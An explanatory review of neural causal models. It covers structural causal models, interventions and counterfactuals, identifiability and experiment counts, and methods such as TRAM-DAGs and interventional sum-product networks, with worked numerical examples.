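# Neural causal models: can neural networks trained on interventional data learn structural causal models and answer interventional queries?

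## What a causal model must contain to predict an intervention

A causal model describes mathematically how the variables in a system affect one another. People use such models to predict the results of actions, such as how many patients would survive if all of them received a certain drug, or how one gene's activity would change if another gene were switched off. One standard form is the structural causal model (SCM), developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In an SCM, each variable has a function that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. A neural causal model is an SCM whose functions are neural networks, which are flexible functions containing many numbers that training adjusts to fit data. Researchers hope these networks can learn how a system works from a mixture of passive observations and experiments, and then predict the results of experiments that nobody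 has run.

A model that only describes how variables vary together can badly mispredict the effect of an intervention. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with an invented drug. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everybody, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Physicians prescribe it mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show, so most of the people who take it would have done well anyway.

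### Structural causal models and interventions

An SCM has four parts: a set V of variables that the model explains, a set U of noise variables whose values are set outside the model, a function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. The function for a variable Vᵢ is an assignment, vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of its direct causes and uᵢ for its noise. This function, or the conditional distribution that results from it, is the variable's mechanism. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Unless stated otherwise, the graph is acyclic, meaning that no variable causes itself, even indirectly. An SCM can represent a hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable that influences two or more measured ones, by letting the measured variables share a noise variable.

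Running the model means drawing the noise at random and evaluating the functions in causal order. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the noise distribution unchanged. The probability that Y = y under the intervention is the total probability of all noise values for which the altered model gives Y = y. Causal prediction relies on the assumption that replacing one mechanism does not change the others.

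A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant or draws its value at random, which cuts the variable off from its causes. A soft intervention changes the mechanism but leaves the causes in place. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines) uses income as an example. Assigning people random incomes is a hard intervention, while adding $10,000 a year to their existing income is a soft one, since education and family background still affect the total. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from genetics. A gene knockout is hard because it suppresses a gene completely and removes its dependence on the genes that regulate it, while a knockdown is soft because it only weakens the gene's expression.

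Both sorts of intervention fit one formula. If the variables have no hidden common causes, their joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, p(xⱼ | paⱼ), where paⱼ are the direct causes of xⱼ. An intervention replaces the factors of its targets, the variables whose mechanisms it changes. After a hard intervention, the new factor is p(xⱼ), which does not depend on paⱼ.

### Three models that fit the same data

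Suppose X and Y are binary, and in a very large sample both are 0 in 40% of cases, both are 1 in 40%, only X is 1 in 10%, and only Y is 1 in 10%. At least three SCMs produce exactly these frequencies.

In model A, X causes Y. A fair coin determines X, and Y equals X with probability 0.8 and takes the opposite value otherwise. In model B, Y causes X. A fair coin determines Y, and X equals Y with probability 0.8. In model C, a hidden fair coin U affects both variables, and neither affects the other. X always equals U, and Y equals U with probability 0.8.

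In all three models, observing X = 1 implies that Y = 1 with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If an experimenter instead forces X to 1, Y still depends on X in model A, so Y = 1 with probability 0.8. In model B, the intervention removes the only function connecting the two variables, so the probability that Y = 1 stays at 0.5. In model C, Y still depends on U, which is 1 half of the time whatever the experimenter does to X, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. This experiment distinguishes model A from the other two, but it can't distinguish B from C. Forcing Y to 1 and observing X can, because X = 1 with probability 0.8 in model B and 0.5 in model C.

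| Model | P(Y=1 given X=1), no intervention | P(Y=1) under do(X=1) | P(X=1) under do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B: Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C: hidden U causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Observational, interventional and counterfactual questions

The first column of numbers answers an observational query, a question about the system left alone. The other two columns answer interventional queries, which are questions about the distribution of some variables under an intervention. Pearl's hierarchy adds a higher level, the counterfactual query, which asks what would have happened in an observed case if something had been different. For example, given a unit with X = 1 and Y = 1, would Y still have been 1 if X had been 0?

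The table does not determine the answer to that question, even when model A's graph is known to be right, because the answer depends on how the noise enters the function. Suppose the noise in model A is a biased coin that determines whether Y copies X or flips it. In a unit with X = 1 and Y = 1, Y must be copying X, so with X = 0 the unit would certainly have had Y = 0. But the noise could also be two independent coins, one that sets Y when X = 1 (giving 1 with probability 0.8) and another that sets Y when X = 0 (giving 1 with probability 0.2). Because the coins are independent, the same unit would still have had Y = 1 with probability 0.2 if X had been 0. Both versions give the same distributions for every observation and every experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a more extreme pair of models that would produce identical results in randomised trials. For a treated patient who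 has died, the probability that the patient would have lived without treatment is 0 in one model and 1 in the other.

Predicting an intervention therefore takes less than a full SCM. According to Pearl's short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a graph with a conditional distribution for each variable (a causal Bayesian network) is enough to compute interventional probabilities, while counterfactual ones require the functions themselves, or at least some of their properties. Experimental results determine only some counterfactual probabilities, which Shpitser and Pearl (2012) characterised in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. They do not determine the joint probability of a unit's outcomes with and without a treatment, unless one adds an assumption such as that the treatment never makes the outcome worse. More recently, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) examines which counterfactual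 distributions physical operations can sample directly. The difficulty arises when a query needs two versions of the same variable in the same unit.

### What observation leaves open

A quantity is identifiable if every model that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the data gives the same value for it. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is not identifiable from the joint distribution of X and Y alone, because models A and B give different values for it, and drawing more samples would not change this. If we also assume that X causes Y and that they have no hidden common cause, it becomes identifiable without further data, and its value is 0.8.

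A Markov equivalence class is the set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences, so those independences cannot distinguish between them. The graphs of A and B, with one arrow each, form such a class because neither implies any independence. With three variables, observational data can sometimes determine the direction of the arrows. If X and Y are independent but become dependent after conditioning on a third variable Z, then both arrows point into Z, given the usual assumption that independences in the data reflect the graph. The chain X → Z → Y and its reverse remain indistinguishable because the only independence either implies is that of X and Y given Z. Bareinboim and colleagues use this pair to show that equivalent graphs can predict different effects of an intervention. Suppose each variable in the chain copies its predecessor with probability 0.9. Both directions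 produce the same observational distribution, but do(X=1) gives Y = 1 with probability 0.82 if the chain runs from X to Y, and 0.5 if it runs from Y to X.

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that such examples are typical. For almost every SCM, another SCM gives the same answers to all questions at one level but a different answer to some question at the next. "Almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between observation and intervention. For any system whose variables depend on each other, the proof builds a second SCM that gives the same observational answers, but in which a single hidden variable drives all the variables and none of them affects another, as in model C. Exceptions do exist between intervention and counterfactuals. For example, if Y is an exact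 copy of X, with no noise, experiments determine all the counterfactuals too.

Ibeling and Icard (2021) reached a similar conclusion with different mathematics in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They proved that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager", or topologically negligible, set of SCMs. Making the learner more powerful does not help either, since Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved a version of the theorem for neural networks in *The Causal-Neural Connection*.

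*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems with m possible causes and m possible effects in which no amount of observational data gives any information about which arrows exist. A learner with only observational data recovers the system's responses to single interventions with probability at most 2 to the power −m², which is about one in 34 million when m is 5. Its estimate of a randomly chosen interventional probability is off by at least 0.25 on average. The family was built as an extreme case, and the results rule out causal inference from observations only for learners that assume nothing about the mechanisms or the graph.

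### What each experiment adds

A hard intervention on X gives information about the arrows that leave X. If Y responds, X is a cause of Y, directly or through other variables. The intervention can't reveal which arrows enter X, because it cuts them. One experiment on one variable is therefore seldom enough, and the choice of variables matters.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012; first presented in 2005) works out how many experiments a learner needs to find the whole graph. It counts passive observation as an experiment and assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback, no selection bias, and perfect knowledge of the independences in each experiment. Randomising exactly one of two variables shows whether an arrow runs from that one to the other. Randomising neither shows whether an arrow connects them but may not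 show its direction. Randomising both gives no information about the pair. In the worst case, each pair needs either a test in both directions or a test in one direction plus an experiment that randomises neither.

The most efficient plan randomises half of the variables in the first experiment, half of each half in the second, and so on until, for every pair, some experiment has randomised one variable but not the other. This takes log₂(N) experiments for N variables, and a round of passive observation brings the total to log₂(N) + 1 (rounded down if N is not a power of two). No plan can guarantee success with fewer. For eight variables the total is 4. It rises to 5 if each experiment can randomise at most two variables, and to 7, or N − 1, if each can randomise only one. *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (2004) derived this last bound.

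Eberhardt and Scheines found that soft interventions reduce the number of experiments needed to learn a causal graph. These interventions leave all the arrows in place, so an experimenter can apply many at once without one hiding the effects of another.

| Interventions allowed per experiment | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| One variable | N − 1 | N − 1 |
| Any number of variables, independently | log₂(N) + 1 | 1 |

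The single soft experiment requires more statistical tests, and therefore more samples, and it is less robust to hidden common causes. Model C illustrates the problem with hidden common causes. Suppose that an experimenter can only weaken X's dependence on U, not set X outright, so that X copies U with probability 0.6. Units with X = 1 will then have Y = 1 with probability 0.56, although X has no effect on Y. Randomizing X would make this probability exactly 0.5. Soft interventions can sometimes reveal the right graph despite hidden common causes, but for some graphs they cannot.

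The classical bound on the number of interventions does not cover model C, because it assumes there is no hidden common cause. Under that assumption, passive observation plus one intervention is enough for two variables, and it separates A from B. If C is also possible, the learner may need to intervene on both X and Y. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments are always enough for N variables when hidden common causes are possible, which would mean two experiments here.

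Counting information leads to the same number of experiments. *The Causal Description Gap* gives a bound for hard interventions. If the candidate models predict at most R different results for any one experiment, that experiment can supply at most log₂(R) bits. Each experiment on X or Y has two possible results across models A, B and C, so it supplies at most one bit. Picking one model out of three takes about 1.6 bits, so at least two experiments are needed. These counts don't include the number of samples each experiment requires, and collecting enough samples often takes more resources.

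*Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) compared interventional records with additional observations in a system that learns causal graphs from images. The system recovered the true graph with 1,800 interventional records. When it received the same number of additional observations instead, six edges were left without a direction, as one would expect if the remaining candidate graphs were Markov equivalent. The comparison used a controlled task and three random seeds, so it illustrates the difference between the two kinds of data more than it measures how such systems perform in general. Choosing the intervention targets strategically required no fewer records than taking them in turn.

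### Three roles for a neural network

Neural networks enter this picture in quite different ways, and a success in one does not carry over to another.

A neural network can serve as a single mechanism in a given causal graph. Xia and colleagues give each variable its own network, which takes only that variable's direct causes and its noise as inputs. They reserve the term "neural causal model" for this design, with noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To predict an intervention, one replaces the target variable's network with a constant, as in any other SCM. The graph encodes the causal assumptions, so training only has to learn the function for each mechanism.

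More ambitious methods learn the graph as well. Brouillard and colleagues' method, DCDI, also models each mechanism with a network, but it multiplies the network's inputs by a mask of zeros and ones that determines which variables the network receives. It learns the mask and the networks together. Because the graph is learned, the limits on identifiability apply in full. Observations alone would identify the graph only up to a Markov equivalence class, and interventions narrow that class to an interventional one.

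One can also train a single network to map data and a query directly to an answer, without explicit mechanisms. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) does this with MACE-TNP, a model that learns from many datasets to predict interventional distributions for a new one. Such a network has no separate part for X that a user could remove, and no graph to inspect. The user supplies the intervention as an input and can judge whether to trust the answer only from how the network was trained and how it performs in tests.

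### How researchers test the result

When researchers know the true graph, they usually score a learned graph by its structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts each missing, extra or reversed edge as one error. When they have interventional data, they can instead hold some of it out of training and compute its likelihood under the model. They typically report the average negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. They can also measure the error in the model's estimate of an effect, such as how much the average of Y changes when an intervention moves X from 0 to 1.

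Suppose that model A is true and a learner returns model B. The SHD between them is 1 because one arrow is reversed. The two models score exactly the same on held-out observations. On held-out data from do(X=1), the average negative log-likelihood of Y is 0.50 under model A and 0.69 under model B. The true effect of X on Y is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but the effect under model B is zero.

An SHD of 1 can also be harmless. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) compares two wrong versions of a five-variable graph, one with a superfluous arrow and one with a reversed arrow, each with an SHD of 1. For each version, it counts how many of the 20 ordered pairs of variables would get a wrong interventional distribution. The superfluous arrow caused no errors, because a mechanism's output need not depend on every input, although a mechanism fitted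 to limited data may depend on the superfluous one. The reversed arrow caused eight errors, the most that a single wrong edge can cause among five variables. SHD has another weakness on sparse graphs, where an empty graph may score better than one with many of the true edges and some false ones.

Even so, SHD and similar graph metrics are still the most common. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires et al., 2024) reviewed 167 papers from major machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. All the studies that used simulated data scored the graph, but only 9% tested predictions of interventions. Among studies that used real data, 7.5% tested such predictions. Even when a real dataset contained interventions, 89% of studies did not use them for this purpose. Newer work often chooses the metric to suit the dataset. *PACER* (2026), which presents a method for large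 interventional datasets, scores the graph on a protein dataset that has an expert-compiled graph, and uses the likelihood of held-out interventions on gene data that has no known graph.

Held-out interventions vary considerably in difficulty. They may set a familiar target to a new value, act on a target that no training experiment touched, or combine targets that the training data contained only singly. An SCM with the right graph and accurate mechanisms handles all three in the same way, by replacing each target's mechanism with the value the experimenter sets. A network without explicit mechanisms may succeed at one kind and fail at another, so a good score on new values is weak evidence that it can predict the effects of intervening on new targets.

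Good predictions also do not prove that the graph is right. If model C is true and the held-out experiments all set X, model B gets a perfect score even though its graph includes an arrow that does not exist. *CausaLab* (2026), a test environment in which language models investigate simulated systems, found that models can predict well without recovering the graph. GPT-5.2 solved most of the prediction tasks from observations alone, but it needed a mixture of observations and interventions to recover the graph. With GPT-5-mini, one change to the set-up made predictions more accurate but the recovered graphs worse, especially in systems of six variables. Even in systems of three or four variables, where the models predicted well, the interventions they chose left more than one SCM compatible with the evidence.

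## Neural networks as parts of a model whose causal graph is given

People sometimes know, or are willing to assume, which variables in a system affect which others, but don't know the exact form of each relationship. They can then draw the causal graph themselves and train neural networks to model these relationships. TRAM-DAGs (2025) learn each relationship from observational data and use these to calculate the effects of interventions. Interventional sum-product networks (2021) instead learn from the results of interventions.

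### Why observational data can be enough

*Interventional Sum-Product Networks* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated system in which age affects eating habits, both affect health, and health affects mobility. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how to answer an interventional query from observations. In it, half the population is young, and 80% of young people but 20% of old people eat well. Among the young, 90% of those who eat well are healthy, compared with 70% of those who eat badly. Among the old, the figures are 60% and 40%. Eating well therefore raises the chance of good health by 20 percentage points at either age. A comparison that ignores age gives a gap of 38 points (84% against 46%), because most people who eat well are young.

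If the graph is right and there is no hidden common cause, the joint distribution is p(age) × p(food | age) × p(health | age, food). Training maximises the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the data. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log-likelihood has a separate term for each mechanism. Each network can therefore learn its mechanism from ordinary records. With enough data, the network for health will output the four percentages above.

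Those percentages also hold under an intervention. Nothing hidden links food to health, so among people of the same age, those who eat well don't differ systematically from the others in anything else that affects their health. Their health is what the others' would be on the same diet. To predict the effect of do(food = f), one discards p(food | age), keeps the other two factors and sums over age:

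p(health | do(food = f)) = Σ p(age) × p(health | age, f)

If everyone ate well, 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% would be healthy, compared with 55% if everyone ate badly. The difference of 20 points is the correct effect. The supplement to *Interventional Sum-Product Networks* derives the same formula for the full system.

In larger systems the sum has too many terms, so a computer samples instead. It draws an age, sets food to the chosen value, draws health from the health network given age and food, and then draws mobility given health. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of every variable under the intervention.

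### TRAM-DAGs

Sick and Dürr (2025), in *Interpretable Neural Causal Models with TRAM-DAGs*, represent each mechanism with a transformation model (TRAM). DAG stands for directed acyclic graph. A transformation model converts a variable X into noise with a fixed, bell-shaped distribution, the standard logistic:

P(X ≤ x | pa) = F(h(x | pa)), where F(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here pa stands for the values of X's direct causes. The function h always increases with x, and its shape can depend on pa. The x at which h equals 0 is the median of X given pa, because F(0) = 0.5.

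For a continuous variable, h is a weighted sum of smooth curves called Bernstein polynomials, with weights that increase from each curve to the next so that h never falls. In the most flexible version, a neural network computes all the weights from the direct causes. In a simpler version, the shape of h is fixed and each cause only shifts it up or down. If the shift is β times the cause, raising the cause by one unit multiplies the odds that X is below any given threshold by e^β, so the effect is easy to interpret. For a variable with ordered categories, h is a set of cut-points that divide the noise scale into one interval per category.

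The model gives each continuous observation the probability density f(h(x | pa)) × h′(x | pa), where f is the logistic density and h′ is the slope of h. Training maximises the product of these densities over the data. To sample a variable, the program draws noise u and solves h(x | pa) = u for x. To answer an interventional query, it fixes the intervened variable, skips its model, and samples its descendants in causal order.

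Answering a counterfactual query starts with recovering the noise from the observed values. In one of Sick and Dürr's simulations, X₃ = X₁ + 0.5X₂³ + noise, and one unit has X₁ = 2, X₂ = 1.5 and X₃ = 0.81. Its noise must have been 0.81 − 2 − 1.69 = −2.88. If X₂ had been 0, the same noise would have given X₃ = 2 − 2.88 = −0.88. A TRAM-DAG does the same with its fitted functions. This doesn't work for categorical variables, because a whole interval of noise values produces the same category, so the exact value can't be recovered.

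Sick and Dürr state that if all variables are continuous and observed, a TRAM-DAG that reproduces the observational distribution also gives the right interventional and counterfactual answers. For counterfactuals, however, the real mechanisms must also increase with their noise. Suppose Y = U when X = 0 and Y = −U when X = 1, where U is symmetric around zero. The model Y = U fits every observation and every experiment. But for a unit with X = 0 and Y = 1, it predicts that Y would still have been 1 if X had been 1, but the true answer is −1. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) gives a general condition for mechanisms in which each noise value produces a different outcome, which is that all models that fit the data must recover the same noise, up to a relabelling that doesn't depend on the causes. The example fails this condition because the relabelling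 flips the sign of the noise only when X = 1.

Sick and Dürr tested the system on simulated data. With 40,000 samples from a three-variable system, the fitted coefficients were 1.98, −0.21 and 0.26, and the true values were 2, −0.2 and 0.3. In a related test, they raised X₁ by one unit and measured the change in the odds that X₂ was at most −1. The coefficient fitted to observational data, which they print as both 2.02 and 2.05, implies that the odds rise by a factor of 7.5 to 7.8. In the simulated experiment, they rose by a factor of 7.74 (95% confidence interval 7.16 to 8.38).

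These tests were favourable because transformation models had also generated the data. *Position* (2025) warns that synthetic tests often match a method's assumptions, which can hide its weaknesses.

Another simulation generated data without transformation models. X₁ has a distribution with two humps, X₂ = −X₁ + noise, and X₃ = X₁ + 0.25X₂ + noise. The TRAM-DAG reproduced the humps and closely matched the distribution of X₃ when X₂ was set to −3, −2 or 0. A causal normalizing flow, which turns noise into data through invertible neural networks, missed the humps, but it could only shift and rescale its inputs. Sick and Dürr also tried a more flexible flow, which fitted the observational data about as well as the TRAM-DAG. The TRAM-DAG's advantage therefore came from flexibility, which transformation models share with other methods. On counterfactuals, the TRAM-DAG slightly outperformed CAREFL,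 an earlier flow-based method.

### Interventional sum-product networks

A sum-product network computes a joint distribution from distributions of single variables, which are its leaves. Product nodes multiply distributions over separate sets of variables, which treats those sets as independent. Sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions over the same variables, which allows dependence between those variables.

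In model A from the previous section, X is a fair coin and Y equals X with probability 0.8. A sum node with two equal weights can represent this model. One branch has X = 1 and gives Y = 1 with probability 0.8, and the other has X = 0 and gives Y = 1 with probability 0.2. A single pass through the network gives P(Y = 1) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The time this takes is proportional to the number of links in the network. By contrast, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2021) proved in *A Taxonomy for Inference in Causal Model Families* that computing such probabilities exactly is NP-hard in SCMs with learned functions, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. TRAM-DAGs avoid the problem by sampling, which gives approximate answers.

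An interventional sum-product network (iSPN) adds a second neural network, called a gate, that outputs all the weights and leaf parameters of the sum-product network. The gate's input is a table of zeros and ones showing which arrows remain in the causal graph after the intervention removes those pointing into its target. For example, randomising Y in model A removes the arrow from X to Y, so the gate should output a probability of 0.5 for Y = 1 in both branches. Training adjusts the gate to maximise the likelihood of samples from each intervention, given the matching graph.

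Zečević and colleagues tested iSPNs on four simulated systems with four to eight variables, using 100,000 samples for the health system and 10,000 for each of the others. The gate had only two hidden layers of ten units each. Most interventions randomised one variable uniformly. They scored predictions by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and true distributions, which is zero if the distributions are identical. The baselines were two neural density estimators, MADE and a mixture density network.

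| Model | Range of average divergence across four queries |
|---|---|
| iSPN | 0.001 to 0.013 |
| MADE | 0.015 to 0.588 |
| Mixture density network | 0.079 to 0.263 |

MADE was slightly better on three variables, two in one system (0.002 against 0.003 for both) and one in another (0.004 against 0.009). The iSPN also matched DoWhy, a standard causal inference library, at estimating average effects, including in a case where confounding made a simple regression fail.

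These results concern interventions for which the iSPN had training samples, so they don't test whether it can predict the effects of new ones. The gate can't distinguish interventions that set the same target to different values, because its input is the graph, which doesn't include those values. If the target has no causes, the intervention removes no arrows, so the gate receives the same input as when nobody intervenes. Unlike a TRAM-DAG, an iSPN has no separate mechanisms that it can combine to predict the effects of interventions on any variable. But an iSPN that learns the result of a randomised experiment directly doesn't need the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. The taxonomy paper classes iSPNs as "partially causal", since they need interventional data and can't answer counterfactual queries.

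### When the graph is wrong or a cause is hidden

The example of age, food and health shows how mistakes in the graph affect the answer. The figures are what perfectly fitted networks would give with unlimited data.

| Graph given to the model | Healthy if everyone eats well | Healthy if everyone eats badly | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| No arrow from age to health | 84% | 46% | 38 points |
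| No arrow from age to food | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| Arrow from food to health reversed | 65% | 65% | None |

Without the arrow from age to health, the health network receives only food as input, so its estimate of the effect of diet includes part of the effect of age. Omitting the arrow from age to food doesn't change the answer here, because the intervention discards the mechanism for food. It would change the answers to other queries. For example, if everyone were young, 86% would be healthy, but the model without this arrow would predict 80%. The model with the reversed arrow fits the observational data perfectly, as model B did in the previous section.

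An extra arrow is less serious, as the five-variable comparison in the previous section showed. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found a similar pattern in a method that traces a prediction back to its causes. Removing or reversing arrows substantially reduced the method's accuracy, while adding false ones barely reduced it.

Predictions can be fragile when a model's inputs include effects of the outcome or variables that are only correlated with it. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) compared a regression model that used only the outcome's direct causes with one that also used other variables. The model with the additional variables did better under weak interventions, but its worst-case error grew rapidly as the interventions became stronger, while that of the model using only direct causes stayed stable.

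Errors in the graph can also make training less reliable. In *Joint Treatment Effect Estimation from Incomplete Healthcare Data*, Jullian Parra, Catalan Cerezo and colleagues (2026) built a normalizing flow around an expert-supplied graph and tested it on partly simulated health records. The true average effect was −3.48, and the flow estimated −3.57 with the full graph. Removing one confounding path changed the estimate to −3.85 or −3.90, depending on the path. A flow with no graph came closer on average than these two, at −3.38, although its errors for the patients who responded least were more systematic. Both graphs with a missing path kept every arrow from patient characteristics to the outcome, so a perfectly fitted model should have lost no accuracy. The change probably came from training, and in one case the spread between training runs grew 4.5 times.

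A hidden common cause leads to the same error as a missing arrow. If nobody recorded age, the model would again predict 84% and 46%, however many people were in the data. One response is to report a range of answers. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) calculates the effect as a function of how strong the hidden confounding is assumed to be.

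### The coverage condition

Even with the right graph and no hidden causes, the data must include the situations that the intervention would create. Suppose no old people eat well. The data then contain nothing about the health of old people on a good diet, so the network's output for them is a guess. Depending on that guess, the estimated share of people who would be healthy if everyone ate well could be anything from 45% to 95%.

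The coverage condition, often called positivity, rules this out. For do(food = f), it requires that every age group in the population already include some people with food = f. More generally, *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) requires that anything with zero probability in the observational data also have zero probability under the intervention. Not every combination of values needs to occur. In an example from *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024), each treatment only needs a positive probability given the adjustment variable.

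No finite dataset covers every value of a continuous variable, so a network has to fill the gaps, which relies on the assumption that the mechanism is smooth. Filling gaps between observations is usually safer than predicting beyond them. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that nonlinear models need strong assumptions to predict outside the range of the training data.

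Sick and Dürr's simulation with two humps shows how easily a gap in the data can be missed. The values −3, −2 and 0 for X₂ are all common in the data, but not in combination with every value of X₁. About half the units have X₁ near −2, which normally makes X₂ close to 2. Such a unit would have X₂ = −3 only if its noise were five standard deviations below average, which happens about three times in ten million. Much of the predicted distribution under do(X₂ = −3) is therefore extrapolation. The extrapolation probably succeeded because X₃ depends linearly on both causes. If the relationship had been curved in that region, the training data would have looked almost the same, but the prediction could have been wrong.

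In *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models*, Herzog, Dürr and colleagues (2026) fitted a TRAM-DAG to the records of 1,275 stroke patients and compared its predictions with the results of MR CLEAN, a randomised trial of 500 patients. The model predicted that mechanical thrombectomy, the removal of a blood clot through an artery, would raise the share of patients with a good outcome by 10.8 percentage points. In the trial, the increase was 13.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 21.9.

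That interval is too wide to make this a demanding test. In the same 1,275 records, the share with a good outcome was 8.0 percentage points higher among treated patients, so a simple comparison also gives a result inside the interval. Stronger evidence comes from a set of 1,803 patients that included milder strokes. There, the share with a good outcome was 8.1 points lower among treated patients, largely because doctors tended to treat the more severe cases. A TRAM-DAG trained on that set still gave an estimate inside the trial's interval.

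The model was much less accurate about how many patients would recover. It predicted good outcomes for 38.3% of trial patients without thrombectomy and 49.1% with it, but the actual figures were 19.1% and 32.6%. Herzog and colleagues suggest that differences between the training patients and the trial patients may explain the errors. The predictions already used each trial patient's age, stroke severity and earlier disability, so the error probably comes from poor extrapolation to severe strokes, which were less common in the training data, or from differences that the model didn't include.

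## Neural models with hidden common causes: when the answer is determined and when it is not

The models in the previous section gave a wrong answer when a common cause was hidden, and nothing in their output revealed the error. A more cautious approach is to include the hidden cause in the graph and then check whether the data still determine the effect. Xia and colleagues designed their 2021 neural causal model for this purpose. Their training procedure returns an estimate if the effect is identifiable and a failure message if it isn't.

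### Hidden causes as shared noise

Each noise variable in the model is uniform between 0 and 1 and feeds into the feedforward networks of one or more measured variables. To build the model from a causal graph, one creates a shared noise variable for each group of variables in which every pair has a hidden common cause, as long as no other variable could be added to the group. A variable with no hidden common cause gets its own noise variable. The theory covers acyclic graphs whose variables have finitely many values.

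Using uniform noise doesn't limit the model, because a network can turn it into any other distribution. For a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.3, the network outputs 1 whenever the noise is below 0.3. The shared noise also doesn't need to resemble the real hidden cause, so a single number between 0 and 1 can stand in for income, genes and upbringing together.

When X causes Y and a hidden common cause affects both, the model has one noise variable u and two networks, which compute X from u and Y from X and u. If X and Y are binary, each value of u fixes the value X takes without intervention and one of four ways for Y to respond: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. This gives eight kinds of unit. However complicated the real hidden cause is, the answers to questions about X and Y depend only on how common each kind is. The model can reproduce any such mixture by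 dividing the range of u, from 0 to 1, into eight pieces of the right lengths. Bellot and Dhir (2026) use the same count of eight for this graph in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*.

The expressiveness theorem of Xia and colleagues generalises this. For any SCM, there is a neural causal model with the same observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions.

### Why representing the true model is not the same as learning it

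Training only fits a model to the data, and many models may fit equally well. The two neural causal models in the table both reproduce the two-variable data from the first section exactly.

| Noise u | Share of units | X | Y | Y under do(X=1), first model | Y under do(X=1), second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
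| 0.9 to 1 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P(Y=1 under do(X=1)) | | | | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The models differ only in what the network for Y outputs when X is 1 and u is above 0.5. Without an intervention, X is always 0 when u is above 0.5, so that combination never occurs. The output there therefore has no effect on the fit, and training does not determine it.

These two models also mark the limits of what is possible. Setting X to 1 changes nothing for units that already had X = 1, and 40% of all units have X = 1 and Y = 1. The other half of the population had X = 0, and the data contain no information about how they would respond to X = 1. If a fraction q of them would have Y = 1, then

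P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.4 + 0.5q

which runs from 0.4 to 0.9. Bellot and Dhir state the general rule for two binary variables: the probability lies between P(X=1, Y=1) and P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0). They also pretrain a network to estimate such ranges from data.

The neural hierarchy theorem of Xia and colleagues extends the general hierarchy theorem from the first section to these networks. Together with the expressiveness theorem, it means that the candidates always include the right model, but observational data alone are almost never enough to determine which one it is.

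### How the graph can settle the answer

Fixing the graph rules out many candidates, sometimes enough to determine the effect despite a hidden common cause. Suppose a drug X affects recovery Y only by lowering blood pressure Z, and a hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and who recovers but does not directly affect blood pressure. This is the front-door graph. In an invented example, half of the patients take the drug. Blood pressure falls in 90% of those who take it and 10% of those who don't. The recovery rates are as follows.

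| | Pressure falls | Pressure doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 80% | 60% |
| Didn't take it | 40% | 20% |

No hidden cause links the drug to blood pressure, so pressure would fall in 90% of patients if everyone took the drug and in 10% if nobody did. Among patients who made the same choice about the drug, no hidden cause links blood pressure to recovery either. Averaging over those who took the drug and those who didn't, 60% would recover if everyone's pressure fell and 40% if nobody's did. If everyone took the drug, 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% would recover, compared with 42% if nobody did, so the drug's effect is 16 percentage points. In the observed data, 78% of people who took the drug recovered and 22% of those who didn't, a gap of 56 points.

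Every SCM with this graph that fits these data must give 16 points. So one can train any neural causal model with this graph until it fits the data, replace the network for X with a constant, and sample. Xia and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer for every identifiable effect, even if the learned functions and noise are very different from the real ones.

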